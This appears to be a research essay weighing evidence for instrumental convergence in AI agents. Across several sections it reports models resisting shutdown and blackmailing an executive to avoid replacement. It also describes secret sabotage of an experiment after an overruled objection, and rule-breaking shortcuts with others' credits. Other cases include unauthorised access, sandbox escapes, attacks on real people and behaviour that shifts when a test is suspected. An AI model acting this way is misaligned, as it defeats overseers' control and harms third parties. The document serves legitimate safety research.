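The models completed only 3 to 7 percent of tasks in the shop test, so there was little difference in ability to detect. In a similar airline test, they completed 28 to 34 percent, and larger models had both higher effective empowerment and better results.

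Song and colleagues also adapt a theorem showing that, for far-sighted agents, high effective empowerment guarantees a high average value across goals, where value includes a bonus for varied actions. But the theorem assumes that rewards are spread uniformly over all states, that the agent can reach every state, and that it is more likely to choose actions with higher value. Real tasks reward only a few states, so an agent can have a lot of influence and still fail. The theorem also doesn't guarantee the converse, so a low score doesn't show that an agent is weak.

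The measure may be more useful for finding when an agent gains access. In one experiment, agents had to find a username and password on a hidden page before they could use a shop's administration panel. OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, logged in during 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. (True mutual information is never negative, so the minus sign comes from the approximation.) EELMA's inputs did not mark logging in as important. The result suggests that developers could use such scores to decide which actions to review, without first listing every kind of access that might matter. It doesn't show that the agents sought power beyond their tasks, because they needed access to do their work.

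### From small models to real systems

Even 300 yes-or-no facts about an environment can combine into about 10⁹⁰ states, far too many for value iteration to work through one by one. A modeller who wants to test a coding agent that can affect files, accounts and people must therefore treat many different states as the same. There is no agreed way to decide which states to merge, and the choice can change the result, as when merging shades of paint lowered the share of goals that favoured staying on from 9/10 to 1/2. EELMA still has this problem because it treats states as similar if their descriptions have similar embeddings, and these similarities may not match the differences that matter for the agent's goal.

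We also don't know the distribution of goals, and this can matter more than errors in the description of the environment. In the shutdown example with two kinds of damage, let p be the probability that staying on works, and suppose the two kinds of damage are equally likely if it doesn't. Under independent uniform values, the share of goals that favour staying on is 0.5 + p/4. If p is between 0.5 and 0.9, the share is between about 63 and 73 percent. With p fixed at 0.8, changing the assumed goals moved the share between 17 and 83 percent. Learning what kind of goal the agent has would improve this prediction much more than measuring p exactly.

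## What have experiments with AI agents shown about the conditions?

In the shutdown example with two kinds of damage, the prediction depended more on the agent's goals than on its chance of success. Researchers can't look up a trained system's goals, so they put the system in a situation where it could gain something by resisting its operators and record what it does. A single observation is little evidence, because a system can resist shutdown for many reasons. To test instrumental convergence, researchers have to change the situation and see whether the behaviour changes as the theory predicts.

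An experimenter can hold the goal fixed and change the available options. For example, the agent does the same task in every run, but extra compute helps in only half the runs. An agent that seeks compute as a means should take it only when it helps.

The experimenter can also keep the options fixed and change the goal. This tests convergence itself, the claim that many different goals favour the same means. The goals have to include some that the means wouldn't serve. Suppose an agent does ten tasks that need extra compute and ten that don't. If it takes the compute in 60 percent of runs on the tasks that need it and 55 percent on the others, usefulness accounts for only 5 percentage points, and the rest may be a habit of taking whatever is available. If the figures are 60 and 5 percent, usefulness accounts for 55 points. Running only the tasks that need extra compute would give 60 percent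 in both cases.

In either design, the wording of the instructions and the agent's permissions should stay the same, or they could explain the difference.

### Early benchmarks

*Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (Pan et al., 2023) introduced MACHIAVELLI, an early attempt to measure power-seeking by AI agents. It has 134 text adventure games with more than half a million scenes. Language models labelled the scenes for power-seeking, harm and ethical violations. Pan and colleagues found some tension between scoring points and behaving ethically, and were able to steer agents towards less harmful play.

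The benchmark doesn't separate the effects of goals from the effects of options, because both change from one game to the next. Each game's writer also decided whether to reward power. If ruthless characters do well in the stories, an agent that learns to score points will learn to be ruthless, whether or not ruthlessness is useful elsewhere.

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*, asked whether models trained by reinforcement learning pursue instrumental goals more than models trained on human feedback. In one case, a model tasked with making money tried to copy itself. Comparing models on the same tasks can show that one kind does this more often, but not that it does so because copying is useful. Testing that would require a matched set of tasks in which copying is useless, which the study doesn't include.

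### Shutdown in the middle of a task

The best-known experiments on shutdown come from Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. In them, a model works through a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, it is told that requesting the next problem will shut it down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it interfered with the shutdown and went on to answer more problems.

The fullest report, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several of them, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted the shutdown to finish the task. How often they did so varied greatly between models and depended on how clearly the prompt told the model to allow shutdown. Models obeyed that instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when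 it was in the user's message.

Stricter instructions usually reduced resistance to shutdown, but Grok 4's resistance rate rose from 93 to 97 percent, according to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*. Thorstad thinks most of the results for the other twelve models may be evidence against widespread resistance.

In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, researchers rebuilt the experiment and changed one thing at a time. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each setting:

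| Setting | Runs in which the model complied |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of the shutdown | 7% |
| The prompt says to allow shutdown | 84% |
| The prompt says shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| As above, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

Their definition of compliance was stricter than Palisade's. A model that looked at a file before accepting shutdown counted as failing to comply, so the first row doesn't mean the model sabotaged 93 percent of runs. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three settings, over 500 runs each. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate in that setting is probably below 0.3 percent.

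Google DeepMind's researchers conclude that unclear instructions caused most of the resistance. The model had orders to finish the maths and to allow shutdown, and couldn't do both. In the researchers' version of the environment, Palisade's clearer prompts worked less well than the researchers' own, which they take as more evidence that small differences in wording matter.

The results are strong evidence against a goal of survival for its own sake. A model with that goal should have resisted both during and after the task, and more strongly when it faced replacement. The results are much weaker evidence against instrumental reasoning. Like the robot that has delivered its milk, a model whose only reason to stay on is to finish its maths has no reason to resist once the maths is done. If obedience is also among the model's goals, a clear order to put shutdown first gives it a stronger reason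 not to resist.

A reader made a similar point in the discussion below the post, arguing that the models recognized that staying on would help but prioritized following explicit instructions. Another participant distinguished a narrow kind of instrumental convergence from a general one. In the narrow kind, a model resists shutdown because it would stop the model's current task. In the general kind, training has left the model with a tendency to preserve itself whatever the task. This participant thought the experiment showed at most the narrow kind. The first reader denied that there was a real difference, because a model that reasons well would recognize in each new task that survival is useful.

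Both are partly right. Reasoning about one task at a time would be enough to produce convergence if survival were useful for most tasks. But an experiment with one kind of task can't show how often survival is useful, or whether the model would act to survive whenever it is. To find out, someone would have to repeat the experiment with many goals, including some that early shutdown doesn't harm.

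Thorstad also separates three claims that people can confuse: that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations, that some future systems will, and that they will do so when the result would be an existential catastrophe. The maths experiments provide direct evidence only about the first.

### Threats of replacement

In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), models ran the email system of a fictional company. In the main scenario, a model learned from the emails that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. The Jerusalem Post reported that Claude Opus 4 had the highest rate of blackmail and similar misconduct, at 96 percent.

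This study comes closer to a proper test because it separately varied two conditions: a conflict between the model's assigned goal and the company's new direction, and the threat of replacement. Either condition alone led some models to blackmail, but no model did so when both were absent. Explicit instructions not to do such things reduced the blackmail but didn't end it.

One version of the experiment kept the threat of replacement but removed the goal conflict, because the new model would have the same goal as the old one. An agent that cares only about its goal has little reason to resist a successor that will pursue it equally well, but some models still blackmailed the executive. This doesn't fit a purely instrumental reason to survive, unless the model doubted that its successor would do the job.

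The scenario also resembled a story, with a secret, a threat and few other ways out, and a model trained on a great deal of fiction could predict what usually happens next. Anthropic later gave a similar explanation. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company now traces the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, and says its newer models no longer show it.

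Other work suggests that self-preservation depends on the prompt. Fortune (2026) describes a Google DeepMind study in which prompts that stressed the importance of the model's goal led to scheming. Without such language, the risk that a model would scheme or commit sabotage to preserve itself fell to almost zero. The team added that businesses almost never write such prompts.

In experiments that didn't stress goals, researchers at the University of California found that models sometimes protected *another* model from shutdown. Instrumental convergence is a poor explanation for this, because keeping a second model running doesn't obviously help the first with its own task. The researchers suggest that the models may have learned the pattern from human data, in which people protect those they care about, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents (Fortune, 2026).

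*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) gives another example of resistance that doesn't seem to be about power. A model works as a research agent on an experiment that would remove a model's internal representations of introspection. The project leader has already overruled the agent's objection. Lynch and colleagues ran twelve models 20 times each. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs and hid this from the team in 11. Ten of the other eleven models never interfered secretly, though most of them sometimes interfered openly.

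The models seem to have objected to what the experiment would do, so they were apparently interfering to pursue a value they already held. Their interference still worries people who want to keep control, but a theorem about most goals doesn't explain it. Lynch and colleagues also warn that they deliberately searched for failures and adjusted the scenario to particular models. Even if a scenario were chosen fairly, no failures in 20 runs would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 16 percent.

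### Changing what is useful

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) is the study closest to the standard set out above. It uses seven office-style tasks, such as keeping a cloud service within its budget or finishing an analysis before a machine goes out of service. Each task has an official procedure and a shortcut that the prompt never mentions. Depending on the task, the shortcut involves taking resources that belong to someone else, interfering with a shutdown, or breaking some other rule.

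Ten models did every task three times under each of eight conditions, for 1,680 runs in total. Software checked the final state of each environment to see whether the model had used the shortcut, so the result didn't depend on what the model wrote about its motives. After two corrections by hand, the count was 86 runs, or 5.1 percent. Each condition had 210 runs:

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut |
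|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| Baseline, with monitoring | 6 |
| Baseline, with a vague policy | 14 |
| Baseline, with critical stakes | 4 |
| Baseline, with critical and existential stakes | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

The comparison between the two permitted conditions best isolates the effect of the shortcut's usefulness, because the goal and the permission stay the same. Use of the shortcut falls from 17 runs to 1. The policy is equally clear in both conditions, so its clarity can't explain the drop. If the runs were independent, the difference would be almost four standard errors. They aren't quite independent, since the same ten models did the same seven tasks, but the result is hard to explain without some sensitivity to usefulness.

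Blocking the official route changes the agent's options more drastically, because the shortcut becomes the only way to finish. The number of runs in which models used it rose from 4 to 37. An agent that cared only about finishing would have used the shortcut whenever it could, but models left it alone in 173 of the 210 blocked runs. In one budget task, GLM-5.1 used another team's credits without the required approval, while GPT-5.5 reported that it was 500 credits short and left the task unfinished. These results illustrate Thorstad's distinction between what would help with a goal and what an agent will pursue.

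Raising the stakes had no clear effect. The theory predicts roughly this when the official route is open, so the result is weak evidence against instrumental reasoning. Suppose success has a value of 1, breaking a rule carries a penalty of 0.1, and the official route works 99 percent of the time. The shortcut can add at most 0.01, so success would have to be more than ten times as valuable to justify breaking the rule. If the official route is blocked, the shortcut adds the whole value of success, and the same penalty no longer deters the agent. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues raised the stakes only with the official route open, so raising them with that route blocked would be a better test.

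Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. Three of the seven tasks accounted for 73 cases. Because of this variation, the average of 5.1 percent does not reliably indicate the rate for any particular model or task.

A follow-up again blocked the official route for those two Gemini models on the three tasks, and the models used the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. A general reminder to report problems instead of breaking policy lowered this to 4 of 18, and so did stating the specific rule in the prompt. Another version added a form on which the agent could report that it was stuck, and the report counted as finishing the task. The models again used the shortcut in 4 of 18 runs, and 14 runs ended with an accepted report. Adding a harmless way to succeed therefore worked about as well as repeating the rule, though the comparison is rough with only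 18 runs per group. The form also changed the goal slightly, because a report now counted as success.

These results are good evidence that models respond to usefulness on a given task but, as Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues acknowledge, not evidence of convergence across goals. Their tasks have different goals, but the shortcuts also differ, and some have nothing to do with power. The tasks are also short, and nothing the model does in them is truly irreversible. The theorems' most important case, an irreversible choice where one option leaves many more options open afterward, remains untested.

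### Four explanations of the same behaviour

A model that resists shutdown may be reasoning about means and ends, imitating text about AI, trying to obey unclear instructions, or acting on a habit of finishing tasks that it learned in training. These explanations lead to different predictions when the experimenter changes the situation:

| Explanation | The task is finished | The successor shares the goal | The shortcut is useless | The order to allow shutdown is clear |
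|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental reasoning | Accepts shutdown | Accepts replacement | Ignores it | Depends on how much it values obedience |
| Imitation of text | May resist | May resist | May use it | May resist |
| Unclear instructions | Accepts shutdown | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Accepts shutdown |
| Habit of finishing tasks | Accepts shutdown | May resist | Ignores it | May resist |
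| *Observed* | *Accepted by all three models* | *Some models resisted* | *Used in 1 run of 210* | *Usually accepted, but not by Grok 4* |

The observations conflict with instrumental reasoning in the second column and with unclear instructions in the last. Habit and imitation fit every column, but this is weak support for them, because where the table has "may", they would have fitted either result. The results also come from different models and scenarios, so they may have different explanations. Unclear instructions explain much of the maths experiment. Imitation seems the better explanation of blackmail against a successor with the same goal. Sensitivity to usefulness stands out in the office tasks.

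Imitation can explain almost any result, which is both an advantage and a weakness, because the training text includes machines that resist and machines that submit. To test this explanation, developers have to change the text a model learns from and see whether its behaviour changes too. Anthropic's account of the blackmail results draws on this kind of test. Even so, a model could learn instrumental reasoning from stories and then apply it correctly to new cases, so showing where the reasoning came from wouldn't show that the model doesn't use it.

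Habit is harder to separate from reasoning, because both lead a model to try whatever finishes the task. Three AI models reviewed the 86 cases from the office tasks. After a further check, the review supported classifying 83 of them as deliberate shortcuts to finish the task. In 74 of those, the tested model had tried the official route first. A model that compares plans would do this, and so would one that training has taught to keep trying when something fails. The pressures described in the 2026 papers on training dynamics could produce either kind of model.

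A useful test would make the task pointless partway through, for example by having the user cancel the request while leaving the shortcut available. A model that reasons about ends should then stop, but one acting from a strong habit might continue. The result would help predict where else the behavior will occur, because a habit should be strongest in tasks that resemble training, whereas reasoning about means could carry over to situations no developer anticipated.

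### Real websites and stronger models

Test environments leave out most of what an agent can affect. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes what Claude did when it could reach real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Claude ran commands on a server without authorisation, submitted a sensitive form it should not have, and worked around limits on the data and pages it could reach. Anthropic judged the real-world effects to be minimal.

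Most of these actions gained access that helped with a task, which fits both instrumental reasoning and a habit of getting past obstacles. The cases have no comparison condition, such as the same task without the restriction or with a restriction that didn't matter. They show that agents do such things outside simulations, but not how often or why. They also don't show that Claude wanted access beyond what the task required.

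Newer models seem to do less of this in tests. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 was less likely to leave its sandbox, a closed environment for running software safely. Help Net Security reports that in a sandbox Anthropic had deliberately weakened, Mythos 5.2 used files or login details from outside it in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5.

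The two models faced similar opportunities, so the drop shows that a large opportunity doesn't by itself determine what a model does. But the comparison changes the model and everything about its training at once, so it can't show whether Mythos 5.2 has different goals, gives more weight to rules, or recognises the test more often. Anthropic and UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, have disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

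A low rate can also reflect a lack of ability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models is low, and its first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 puts the risk at "low rather than very low" because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the argument in October 2026. Its best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training.

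If METR is right, we can infer little about more capable models from the absence of serious power-seeking so far. Turner and Tadepalli gave the same explanation for the agents of 2022. But this explanation doesn't account for every case of restraint. GPT-5.5 didn't use the other team's credits, but it could have, since a model with no obvious advantage over it did so in the same situation.

### When a model suspects a test

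An experiment is informative about deployment only if the model would behave the same way there. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Its behaviour in those cases may depend on what it thinks evaluators want to see.

A calculation shows how much this can matter. Let s be the share of runs in which a model suspects a test, a its rate of misbehaviour in those runs, and b its rate in the others. The rate an experimenter observes is

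sa + (1 − s)b

Suppose a model misbehaves in 3.1 percent of runs and suspects a test in 96 percent. (These figures come from different tests of Mythos 5.2, so this is only an illustration.) If the model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, its misbehavior rate in the other runs, b, is 0.031/0.04, or 77.5 percent. If suspicion makes no difference, b is 3.1 percent. The observed rate is consistent with both. If the model suspected a test in only 10 percent of runs, b could be at most about 3.4 percent, and the experiment would be much more informative.

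Models don't always behave better when they suspect a test. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in about 55 percent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it stated that it was a test. But in the maths experiment, Google DeepMind found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning often raised the possibility that getting past the shutdown was the real puzzle. Among the runs in which the model didn't comply, this happened in 33 percent in the original setting and in 89 percent when the prompt had told it to allow shutdown. A model that resists because it thinks it is supposed to win a puzzle isn't protecting itself. In the experiment on introspection, suspicion made little difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered secretly in 7 of the 12 runs in which it mentioned a possible evaluation and in 4 of the other 8.

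A model can also be wrong about whether its surroundings are real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. We can't treat four in 481 million as a rate, because most of those runs gave the model no opportunity to gain such access.

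In a UK AISI test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the evaluation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

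Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right for safety, since a model that excuses harm as simulated can make the same mistake in deployment. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a simulation deserves less weight, because a model with very different goals might behave the same way. Both kinds of behaviour are harder to interpret as evidence about instrumental convergence when the model is suspicious, because the experimenter no longer knows which goal its action was meant to serve. A model that takes extra access might be trying to complete the assigned task, solve what it believes is a puzzle, or get a good score from the evaluator.

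In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic used the models' internal activity to look for choices shaped by awareness of a test. It found them in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models, but gave little indication of how the awareness changed those choices, or by how much. To find out, researchers could run the same task with the same options while making the model more or less confident that the situation is real. If they also varied whether extra access helps with the task, they would need at least four groups of runs to cover every combination. If the model takes the access only when it helps, and does so equally often whether it believes or doubts that the setting is real, suspicion would no longer be a good explanation for its choices.
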